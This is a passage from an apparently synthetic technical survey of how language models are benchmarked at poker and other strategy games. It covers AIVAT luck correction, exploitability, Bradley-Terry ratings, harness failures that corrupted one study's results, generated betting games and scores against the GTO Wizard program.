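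Pairing multiplies the number of hands needed by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a player's results in the two halves of a pair. If the luck reversed perfectly, ρ would be −1 and all of the luck would cancel. In practice, the hands diverge as soon as somebody plays differently. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), a benchmark in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, describes one deal that gave the same seat a pair of aces in several games. Depending on who was playing, that seat lost 72 chips or won as many as 467.

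Plomecka and colleagues found that pairing narrowed the uncertainty in their poker results to 0.900 of its former width. The number of matches needed is proportional to the square of that width, so pairing achieves the same precision with 19% fewer matches. Their figure probably understates the benefit of pairing for measuring chip winnings, because they recorded only who won each 100-hand match.

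### AIVAT

Burch and colleagues' method requires knowing the full strategy of at least one player. This is realistic when a language model plays against a poker program, because the program can report how often it would have taken each action with every hand it might have held. The method removes luck from the actual result by averaging over the hands the program could have held and correcting for each lucky or unlucky event during the game.

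Kuhn's three-card game can illustrate all of this. In one example hand, the model is player 1 and has the Q, and the program is player 2 and plays the equilibrium strategy. The model checks, the program bets and the model calls. The model wins two chips if the program has the J and loses two if it has the K. The program bets with every K and a third of its Js, so when it bets, it has the K three-quarters of the time. The model can't see the card, so it would have called either way. AIVAT therefore scores the showdown as ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, whichever card the program held.

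Next come the corrections. At equilibrium, player 1 averages −1 with the J, −1/3 with the Q and 7/6 with the K, for an overall average of −1/18. Drawing the Q was therefore slightly unlucky, by 5/18 of a chip, and AIVAT adds that back. The program's bet was unlucky too. It lowered the model's prospects from −1/3 to −1, so AIVAT adds another 2/3. The total is −1/18, exactly the value of the game. The other ways of playing the Q work out like this, in chips:

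| How the hand goes | Actual result | Averaged over the program's cards | Correction for the draw | Correction for the program's action | AIVAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, bet, call | +2 or −2 | −1 | +5/18 | +2/3 | −1/18 |
| Check, bet, fold | −1 | −1 | +5/18 | +2/3 | −1/18 |
| Check, check | +1 | +1 | +5/18 | −4/3 | −1/18 |
| Model bets, program folds | +1 | +1 | +5/18 | −3/2 | −2/9 |
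| Model bets, program calls | −2 | −2 | +5/18 | +3/2 | −2/9 |

The actual results range from −2 to +2 chips, but the AIVAT score depends only on whether the model checked or bet. Betting the queen scores 1/6 of a chip less than checking it, which is the regret of that bet. A single hand therefore shows the mistake, even if the program folded and the model won the pot.

In general, for a hand that ends at *z*, the formula is

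$$\text{AIVAT}(z)=\frac{\sum_{z'\in W}\pi(z')\,v(z')}{\sum_{z'\in W}\pi(z')}+\sum_{H}k_H(z)$$

$$k_H(z)=\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-U(o)$$

Here *W* contains the endings that differ from *z* only in the known player's hidden cards, and *v* is the payoff. The weight π of a point is the contribution of chance and the known player to the probability of reaching it. Each *H* is a group of points that differ only in those cards and at which chance or the known player acts. The probability of action *a* at *H*, averaged over the group with weights π, is *p*(*a*), and *o* is the action that followed. The function *u* is any estimate of how good the position is after an action, and *U*(*a*) is its average, weighted by π, over the points that *a* leads to from *H*. The sum in *k* is the estimated value before the action, and *U*(*o*) is the estimated value after it.

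The corrections cannot favour either player on average. For a single event with known probabilities *p*(*a*), the correction is Σ*p*(*a*)*u*(*a*) − *u*(*o*). Action *a* happens with probability *p*(*a*), so *u*(*o*) averages Σ*p*(*a*)*u*(*a*) and the correction averages zero. This is true for any *u* that the evaluator fixes in advance. A poor *u* would leave more luck in the scores but wouldn't shift their average. The argument also holds when cards are hidden, because the unknown player has seen the same things at every point in *H*, so that player's probability of getting there is the same for all of them and cancels out. For the same reason, a model can't raise its expected score by adapting its play to the scoring method.

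Burch and colleagues had only a crude *u* for no-limit hold'em, but AIVAT still reduced the standard deviation from 25.962 chips to 8.095 (the big blind was two chips). The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so this 3.2-fold reduction cuts that number to about a tenth. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation to 21.293, so most of the gain came from knowing one player's strategy.

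AIVAT can do less for language models because the evaluator doesn't know their strategies. The model's own randomness stays in the scores. If it sometimes checks the Q and sometimes bets it, its scores jump between −1/18 and −2/9. When two language models play each other, neither strategy is available, so the evaluator can correct only for the cards, which reduces the number of hands needed by about a third. To work out a model's strategy, the evaluator would have to ask it several times at every decision what it would do with each of the 1,326 possible starting hands.

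### Winning against whom?

The top three models at PokerBattle.ai together won $99,128, slightly less than Llama 4 lost. The final standings don't show who won money from whom, but when players vary in skill, winnings depend heavily on how much the weakest player gives away. An opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy gives away nothing, so it is a more stable, though imperfect, benchmark.

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that belongs in the equilibrium strategy but is taken too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to pick each move a third of the time, only frequency mistakes are possible. The table below makes a value mistake possible by adding a fourth option, forfeiting the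 round, which loses to every other move.

| Player's habit | Average result against the equilibrium player | Average result against an ideal opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Rock half the time, the others a quarter each | 0 | −1/4 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Forfeits one round in ten, otherwise random | −1/10 | −1/10 |

A player who always picks rock gets the same average score against the equilibrium opponent as a perfect player. So does a Kuhn poker player who always folds the queen to a bet. Provost and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their benchmark, where models play against a strong program that doesn't adapt to them. They expect the models to be highly exploitable, because the models' actions reveal too much about their cards.

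In a two-player game, a model's loss to an equilibrium player is a lower limit on its exploitability. To measure mistakes in how often the model takes each action, an evaluator needs either an opponent that adapts or an estimate of those frequencies in the same situation. Estimating a rate near one third to within five percentage points takes about 340 repetitions of a single decision.

### Ratings

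Ratings are meant to allow for the strength of the opponents. *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy test with a partly hidden map, has a public table of points per match, which ignores whom each model played. A second ranking therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, the standard tool for tournaments where some players have had harder opponents than others. It gives each player *i* a strength γ and assumes that

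$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. Evaluators usually convert each strength, γ, to the Elo scale used in chess, as 400 × log₁₀ γ. On that scale, a lead of 50 points means winning 57% of the time and a lead of 400 means 91%. In *Age of LLM*, even the adjusted ranking couldn't separate the top three.

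Small gaps between models take many matches to establish. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, calculate from a cautious bound that detecting a 50-point difference between two models takes 356 games. Their own pairs of models had played 10 to 18. In poker the gaps are small because luck has a standard deviation of about 130 big blinds over a 100-hand match. A player with a professional's edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands therefore wins only 51.5% of matches, which is equivalent to 11 Elo points. Recording only the winner of each match, and not the margin, raises the number of hands needed by more than half.

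A deeper problem is that ratings assume one number can describe a player. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each three times in four. If they all play each other equally often, all three get the same rating. If an exact copy of B then joins the tournament, A moves to the top and C to the bottom, although no model has changed and C still beats A.

Vals AI uses a different system, TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Vals AI rates models by their finishing order in a 100-hand game, including the order in which they go broke, so a model's rating depends on survival as well as profit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first in December 2025, but its predecessor GPT-5.1 had ranked seven places below the older GPT-5. The rankings may reflect real differences, but Vals AI found that one model's chip count varied widely when only the cards changed.

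Plomecka and colleagues' arena is the most careful of these systems, and they report its weaknesses in detail. By November 2026, it had 39 models and 147,015 matches in ten games, among them chess, two-player no-limit hold'em, a bargaining game and a board game with hidden stones called Dark Hex. Playing every pair equally often would have taken 384,200 matches. To avoid that, a program fits a Bradley-Terry model for each game every few minutes and computes its confidence *c* that the better-rated model of each pair really is better:

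$$c=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

where *d* is the difference between the fitted strengths on a logarithmic scale, *V* its estimated variance and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Up to a confidence of 0.95, the pair keeps its full target of *T* matches. Above that, the target falls to *T*(1 − *x*³), where *x* rises from 0 to 1 as *c* goes from 0.95 to 1. At 0.98, for example, a pair with a target of 100 plays 78.

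Checking confidence repeatedly makes it easier for a lucky streak to stop play early, and Plomecka and colleagues treat *c* as a scheduling signal rather than a true probability. They tested the rule on an older chess tournament in which every pair had played 40 times. It needed 24% of the matches and picked the same top five in each of 200 replays. This is good evidence for chess, but for poker they have only a simulation with similar noise, where the rule also ranked the players accurately.

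The reported saving of 61.7% is affected by an overcount in two of the games. In these games, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another. The program compared each player with both opponents, so it recorded every match as four results. Counting each match four times roughly doubles the ratio inside Φ, so a confidence of 88% appears as 99% and play stops too soon. In the eight other games, the saving was 61.9%. Plomecka and colleagues disclose the overcount and estimate that the saving for the whole arena would be 58.9% with correct counting, and at least 53.3%.

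Their overall leaderboard gives each game the same total weight. Otherwise the 29,932 poker matches would count more than three times as much as the 8,838 chess matches. Changing the weights has little effect on the order of the models, since the same four rank highest under six of the seven weighting rules they tried. But the order does depend on which models play each other. When they simulated removing a top-three model and adding it back under the scheduling rule, its rating ended 61 to 71 points below the original, because the scheduling program soon stopped giving it one-sided matches and left it with mostly close ones.

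A model's overall rating can hide how well it plays games with hidden information. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the first release, 247 and 243. In four board games with nothing hidden, Opus won 54 times, drew once and lost 13 times. In poker it lost 118 of 200 matches, about 2.5 standard errors worse than even, and in bargaining it won only 2 of 22 games and drew 12. But it won 25 of 40 games of Dark Hex, so it wasn't weaker at hidden-information games in general.

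### When the software makes the move

A model always plays a game through software that presents the position, reads the model's reply and submits a move. In 2026, Plomecka and colleagues updated this software for eight of their models and ran them again. The models' weights and training had not changed, but their ratings rose by 20 to 101 points. The ratings of the 15 models whose software was not updated moved by no more than 27 points.

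Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader overall, is first in chess and checkers but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. It uses 46,326 tokens per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model. It may rank last because it keeps running into a limit on length or time, in which case its rating reflects the limit more than how well it plays.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a serious example of this problem in their own work. In March 2026, they published a study of seven language models and 1,855 games. Later that year, they checked it against the raw transcripts and found that much of it was unsupported.

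They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often used up the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software that read the replies then filled in a fixed move without flagging it. In their bluffing game, each player sees a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides how high a claim from the other side to challenge. These were among the worst cases:

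| Game | Model | Moves the software supplied | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Kimi K2 | 99.5% | The lowest claim, so never a bluff |
| Bluffing game | GPT-5-mini | 86% | The lowest claim, so never a bluff |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Kimi K2 | 78% | Defection |
| Sealed-bid auction | Kimi K2 | 88.8% | The equilibrium bid |

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had mostly failed to answer when the study credited it with "strategic defection timing". In the auction, the same failure made it look like a perfect bidder. The fixed moves used in place of missing answers also inflated other models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points, because those models were beating opponents that weren't really playing. Without the affected models, the gap between the best and worst ratings fell from 626 points to 136.

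The March version also used the wrong equilibrium. It reported that the models' bluffing converged to within 4% of an equilibrium rate of 0.340, but that rate came from simplified payoffs that the game didn't use. In an equilibrium of the real game, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest. The correct rate among players with a number from 1 to 3, the group the study measured, is therefore 2/3. In genuine answers, the bluffing rate ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 over the course of the game. The apparent convergence on 0.340 came largely from mixing in the moves of models recorded as never bluffing.

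A third error was in the analysis. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also described the bluffing game in two other ways, and reported that bluffing fell to exactly zero under both. The log files for those versions lacked a field that the analysis program read, so the program found no observations and returned 0.0 instead of reporting missing data. Claude Haiku 4.5's real bluffing rate stayed near 0.59 under all three descriptions, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.08 to about 0.65. The models had answered almost perfectly throughout, so checking their replies would not have revealed the problem.

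Illegal moves cause the same problem as empty replies. The software can prompt the model again, forfeit the game, pick a legal move at random or choose a default, and each option changes what the score means. In poker the natural default is to check or fold, which looks like cautious play. If a model gives no usable answer on a tenth of its hands and the software folds them, the model loses about 7.5 bb/100 in blinds at a two-player table, which is more than a professional's whole edge.

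Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move as valid only if it matches what they can recover from the raw reply. Excluding invalid moves is safer than keeping them, but it introduces its own bias if models run out of tokens mainly on the hardest decisions. Rerunning the experiment with a higher token limit would be better.

### What to report beside a score

A reader can judge a result from a game only if the evaluator gives some facts along with it:

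- The standard error, and what counts as one independent observation. A pair of duplicated deals is one observation, and so is a match in which stacks carry over from hand to hand. When Plomecka and colleagues counted team matches four times, their average margin of error shrank by 8% with no new evidence.
- The smallest edge the test could have detected, worked out before play began.
- Results against each opponent separately, with a note on whether any of them adapt. If one player lost most of the money, also the ranking without that player.
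- The scores of trivial players in the same test, such as one that always folds and one that moves at random.
- For ratings, the list of players, the number of matches per pair and a separate rating for each game.
- For each model, the share of replies that were empty, cut off or illegal, what the software did about them, and the score with and without those moves.
- The token limit, how often each model reached it, and the version of the software around the model.
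- Whether the equilibrium comes from the payoffs in the game's actual code, and whether someone has recomputed the main result from the raw transcripts.

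## How do models play games they have never seen?

Researchers can get a steady supply of new games by having a language model write them. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o1 to write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games. Their benchmark, gg-bench, measures how often a model beats a program that learned each game by playing against itself. GPT-4o and other models without extended reasoning won 7% to 10% of their games, while o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31% to 36%.

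Only 126 of the 1,000 games were usable. Others crashed, never ended, needed too much computing power or lacked an opponent that anyone could reliably beat. Removing them cut the share of combat games from 31% to 9% and raised the share of number games from 20% to 37%. When GPT-4o wrote the games, only ten in 1,000 were usable, and eight of those were close to tic-tac-toe. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that 474 games remained from over 2,000 that several leading models had proposed.

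The win rates in gg-bench also depend on an arbitrary choice of opponent. For each game, Verma and colleagues saved four versions of the program during training and used the loser of the most one-sided pairing as the opponent. This guarantees that the opponent can be beaten. The example games they describe are either fully visible or hide only the players' simultaneous choices, so they test lookahead more than reasoning about hidden facts.

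### A generator made of parts

Shadarevian and colleagues generate each game with GenStrat, an ordinary program rather than a language model. It assembles two-player betting games from prewritten modules, and Kuhn poker is one of the simplest games in the family. The program samples a deck, hand sizes, a betting order and a sequence of phases, which can include auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at cards. Some phases happen only under certain conditions, such as when one player holds a K. Each module includes its own rule text, so the program can also write the rulebook.

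Random assembly produces plenty of bad games. GenStrat plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if:

- the players average more than ten moves each;
- one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner;
- more than 40% of its conditions hold almost always or almost never;
- more than 20% of its phases happen in fewer than 5% of deals;
- part of the game can never happen at all.

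Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 of these to be as different from each other as possible.

Game 4643, one of the 50, uses eight cards, the 10, J, Q and K of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and antes three of the chips. Certain hands give a player a secret role and a look at one of the opponent's cards. After a round of betting, each player may peek at a card at a 50% risk of losing a chip, and both then draw another card. A second round of betting follows, and in some deals the players can then swap cards. The higher total wins, with 3 points added for a pair of Js and 3 subtracted for every K. A K is therefore worth 10 points, the same as a 10, and a pair of Js is worth more than a pair of Qs, so someone who bet on high cards, as in poker, would misjudge many hands.

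Later checks found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks left out or misstated a detail. In reruns with corrected text and code, no model's rank changed by more than one place.

### Measuring what a game demands

Shadarevian and colleagues describe each game on five axes. They calculate these by simulating simple players, without using any results from language models.

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
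| State space | How many different situations the players meet in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between actions changes from one opponent to another |
| Information | How much a player who searches ahead loses by ignoring its own cards when imagining the rest of the deal |
| Precision | How much a small slip costs, such as betting one chip too many |
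| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on the rest of the deal |

Temporal contingency is the axis closest to planning. At each decision, a program tries every legal action under the same 360 sets of conditions. Each set fixes how the player will act later, who the opponent is and where the unseen cards are. The results vary partly because some actions are better on average (*V*ₐ) and partly because some conditions are better whatever the player does (*V*꜀). The remaining variation, *V*ₐₓ꜀, comes from changes in how the actions compare with each other as the conditions change. Temporal contingency is its share of the total, averaged over the decisions that come up in simulated play:

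$$\text{temporal contingency}=\frac{V_{a\times c}}{V_a+V_c+V_{a\times c}}$$

For example, in the first choice of the Stop/Go game, Stop always pays 2, and Go leads to a card worth +6 or −4 that the player can take or decline. If the simulation includes every way of playing the second stage equally often, Go pays 6 a quarter of the time, −4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Go's average is therefore 0.5, which is 1.5 below Stop's, so *V*ₐ is 0.56. With two actions, *V*ₐₓ꜀ is a quarter of the variance of the gap between them, or 3.19. *V*꜀ is also 3.19. The three add up to 6.94, so the score is 3.19/6.94, or 0.46.

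The score is 0.46 whether the dealer turns the card over or leaves it face down, even though that rule determines the right first move. This happens because the simulated players, on average, don't use what they see. GenStrat's simulated players are mostly the better half of 200 random strategies, so its scores probably have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

Shadarevian and colleagues give the more extreme example of a game of guessing a hidden coin flip, which gets the maximum score of 1 although it involves no planning. They acknowledge that the axis doesn't separate planning from the effect of unseen cards.

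### The tournament

Nine models played each other in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September, each against three to five opponents. In total, the models played 20,206 deals, each twice with the seats swapped. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who they were facing. The software played a random legal move when it couldn't read a reply, which happened on at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

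Each model's strength is its expected chip margin against an average member of the group. The fitting works like a Bradley-Terry rating with chips in place of wins. The margin counts both the winner's gain and the loser's loss, so winning three chips gives a margin of six.

| Model | All 50 games (95% interval) | Eight most temporal games (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.73 (1.19 to 2.33) |
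| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.39 (1.08 to 1.74) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.80 (−0.19 to 1.67) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.00 (0.73 to 1.25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.54 (0.18 to 0.93) |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +1.22 (0.64 to 1.80) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.14 (−0.16 to 0.47) |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | −0.26 (−0.58 to 0.06) |
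| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.46 (−0.76 to −0.14) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −1.15 (−1.45 to −0.87) |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.43 (−1.74 to −1.10) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −3.52 (−3.94 to −3.11) |

*Joined in September 2026.

The top four models are too close to rank. Ranking by wins instead of chips gives a somewhat different order (a rank correlation of 0.77), because models that win often but win few chips place higher.

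Shadarevian and colleagues also split the games into thirds by temporal contingency. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 1.8 chips per game in the lowest third, 3.0 in the middle and 5.0 in the highest.

### Why does the gap widen?

Better planning by the stronger models would explain this pattern, since looking ahead should help most when the right action depends on the rest of the deal. But other factors could explain some or all of it.

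Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of the gap between the best and worst models, but the gap still grows on the more temporal games without it, from 1.27 chips over all 50 games to 3.16 over the eight most temporal ones. Larger stakes probably explain part of the growth. On the eight hardest games by a composite of the five axes, the gap in chips is 1.7 times the gap on all 50, but this falls to 1.35 times when each game is scaled by how much its payoffs vary under random play.

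Games with high temporal contingency also tend to have more possible situations. But in a regression on all five axes, 6 of the 11 statistically significant effects were for temporal contingency. Adding rulebook length to the regression barely changed the results.

More than half of what the three weakest models lose to the top six comes from deals where they hold weak hands. The single mistake that loses them the most chips is calling a bet with a weak hand, and avoiding it depends more on knowing what a good hand is than on looking ahead. Differences among the strong models are therefore better evidence about planning. The top six span 0.27 chips over all 50 games and 1.19 over the eight most temporal games, where the intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 no longer overlap. Noise would widen the span somewhat on fewer games, but probably not this much.

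A model might also look ahead but get the rules wrong. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested how well four models, including Llama 3.3 70B, could work out the state of a game after a series of moves. Performance fell as the number of moves grew.

There is some evidence that the rules are not the main obstacle for stronger models. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator for each of ten games and correct it after failed tests, then gave the simulator to a search program. For the two hidden-information games invented for the study, the simulators handled at least 98% of new test moves correctly. The search program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's own play in every game except one of those two. If a model can program a game correctly but still loses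 to a search that uses its program, it probably doesn't look far enough ahead. However, some of Gemini's losses were forfeits for failing to give a valid move in time.

Better estimates of the unseen cards are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A player who estimates the odds well but doesn't think about later moves would also do better in games where the right action depends on what is hidden. The temporal result therefore supports the view that stronger models plan better, but it could equally reflect better estimates.

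GenStrat's calculation can be used to separate the two, because part of *V*ₐₓ꜀ comes only from the player's later choices. In Stop/Go, that part is 13 times as large with the card shown as with it face down. Ranking games by that part alone would test planning better. Another test would be to change one late rule in a generated game, as in Stop/Go.

A language model also graded the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves on a scale from 0 to 3. Each extra point for planning depth was associated with 0.93 more chips in the most temporal third of games than in the others. This is only a correlation, and reasoning about the opponent showed no such correlation.

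### Against an equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games, and ten models played 1,080 matches against these strategies. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval: −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

Breaking even against an equilibrium opponent is limited evidence of skill, because a player can do it while using the equilibrium's actions in the wrong proportions. The result shows that the frontier models rarely choose actions an equilibrium player would never take, but an opponent who studies their strategies might still be able to exploit them.

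The same limit applies to single decisions. Shadarevian and colleagues scored 66,306 of the models' tournament decisions in 24 games, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret on 99.1% of its own decisions. But many of these decisions are easy. Even the weakest models had zero regret on 89% of decisions in the easiest third of the games. The researchers could score only two games in the hardest third. Most of the others were too large to solve, and the models differ most on those games.

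The models also barely randomise. The researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium mixes between actions, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of them. They estimate that an ideal opponent could gain about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra by exploiting this habit, 0.06 against the top models on average and 0.13 against the weakest. These figures are small, but they rest on the assumption that the model plays all its other moves exactly as the equilibrium does. Its full strategy could be much easier to exploit, or slightly harder if two departures from the equilibrium cancel out.

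Playing close to an equilibrium can also lose chips to weak players. In one three-card game, everybody knows who holds the Q, so a bet against that player must come from the J or the K. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy, which is to bluff with the J nine times in thirteen. Llama 3.3 70B always calls with the Q, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each of these bluffs. Although it ranked first overall, GPT-6 Astra finished almost a chip per game below average in this one. In a single deal against an unknown opponent, it could not discover that bluffing was a mistake.

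### When the opponent's strategy is known

In another experiment, three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and Shadarevian and colleagues ran these as programmed opponents. Five models played with a full description of the opponent's strategy added to the rules, and three of them also played without it. On the same deals, models averaged 0.72 more chips per game when told the strategy, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

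For five games, the researchers could also calculate the best response to each program. The table gives each model's result on a scale where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 the best. Sampling error can push a score above 1.

| Model | Told the strategy | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | did not play |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | did not play |
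| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

This is better evidence of planning than the leaderboard. With the opponent's strategy fixed and known, the game becomes a POMDP, in which the player has to infer the hidden cards from the opponent's actions and consider later moves when choosing each one. The best response also depends on the opponent's program, so remembering an equilibrium wouldn't be enough. However, the five games were among those small enough to solve. Gemma, an open model from the middle of the leaderboard, did about as well as the frontier models, which suggests that they were fairly easy games. A comparison with a player that looks only one step ahead would show how much planning they require.

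More reasoning also seems to help, but the evidence is limited. Shadarevian and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in four model families on identical deals. High effort improved results by 0.53 chips per game for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro was statistically significant, and it came from just three games.

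### Beyond betting games

To test whether the ranking was specific to these 50 games, Shadarevian and colleagues predicted the models' strengths on ten new games before any model played them. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. The models' ranking on ten generated card games without betting had a correlation of 0.83 with the main leaderboard.

They also built six quite different games, including a board game with a partly hidden map, a market and a contract negotiation. In each game, the ten models ranked in a similar order to the leaderboard, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.88, or 0.95 for all six games together. The agreement held after controlling for the models' scores on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots by users' votes. With only ten models, much of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak ones, and a single model's rank can vary between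 games. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. The skill that carries over need not be planning, since careful reading and reliable arithmetic would also help in all of these games.

Familiarity with poker doesn't seem to explain the ranking. Once Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for the five axes, a game's distance from Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, a slightly larger research game, had no effect on how closely its ranking of models matched the leaderboard. In chess, by contrast, Pleiss and colleagues found that play got worse as positions became less familiar, though they concede that unfamiliar positions may also be tactically harder. Unfamiliarity may matter less in GenStrat because every game comes with complete rules and a list of legal moves.

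Models sometimes have to discover the rules themselves, as in the puzzle games used by *Witness* (2026). The paper reports that giving Anthropic's Opus 5 the written rules raised its score by 34.1 points to 97.8, close to the maximum. The rules raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B by only 1 point, to 10.1. Learning the rules was therefore a major difficulty for Opus 5, while Qwen3.8-27B did poorly even when it was given them.

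Models also did badly at generated video games. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular games and compared seven models with people who had two minutes to play each one. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and scores were especially low in games that relied heavily on memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves. These games also require reading a screen and timing actions, and the models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would play a card game described in text.

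GenStrat uses single deals, so it doesn't test whether a model can learn how a particular opponent plays, a skill that matters in longer contests. Practice may not help current models much, though. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little sign of improvement when models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game.

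## How well do models play full-scale poker?

Most poker programs built for research play Texas Hold'em. In the two-player version, called heads-up, one player puts a small forced bet into the pot (the small blind) and the other puts in twice as much (the big blind). They swap roles after every hand. The dealer gives each player two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each step. A player facing a bet can fold, call or raise, and otherwise can check or bet. If nobody folds, the pot goes to the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two cards and the five shared ones. "No-limit" means that players may bet any amount up to everything they have.

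These rules make the game very large. With blinds of 50 and 100 and 20,000 chips each, the first player can raise to any of 19,801 amounts, and for any two private cards there are 19,600 possible flops. Even a language model that has read a great deal about hold'em will soon reach a situation that no book covers. Evaluators have no exact answers to grade against in a game this large, but they can play the model against a very strong program instead.

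### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Provost and colleagues published a test of this kind in March 2026. Their program, GTO Wizard AI, approximates an equilibrium strategy. (GTO stands for "game theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play.) It trained by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and it computes its strategy as it plays. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion of the main computer poker competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero but give no measurement of it, and beating Slumbot doesn't establish that. All four researchers work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker-training software built around the program, so they have a commercial interest in their result that every model loses to it.

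Each model played 5,000 hands without tools, and the model and its opponent each started every hand with 200 big blinds. The prompt included the opponent's name and an instruction to maximise expected value. At each decision, the model received its cards, the shared cards, the size of the pot, the legal actions and the betting so far. It had to return an action and a one- or two-sentence explanation. Running GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting took 636 hours and cost $1,915, or 38 cents a hand.

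The scores are adjusted for luck using AIVAT, and the adjustment makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 won chips over its 5,000 hands, at a rate of 29.1 bb/100. AIVAT subtracts 23.5 by averaging over all the hands the program could have held, 9.6 for good luck with the cards, and 13.8 for good luck with the program's random choices, which leaves a score of −17.8. Claude Opus 4.6 also won chips but had a negative score after the adjustment.

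*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) added scores for two newer models. These models played with a plain prompt, as a baseline for comparison with a scaffold of expert rules. The table combines these scores with the earlier ones.

| Player | Score (bb/100) | Standard error | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | −13.2 | 2.5 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | March 2026 |
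| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | 2.8 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | March 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | March 2026 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 | March 2026 |
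| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | March 2026 |
| *Always folds* | −64.6 | 1.7 | March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | March 2026 |
| *Always checks or calls* | −241.0 | 13.4 | March 2026 |
| *Moves at random* | −284.9 | 15.1 | March 2026 |
| *Always bets everything* | −380.6 | 2.2 | March 2026 |

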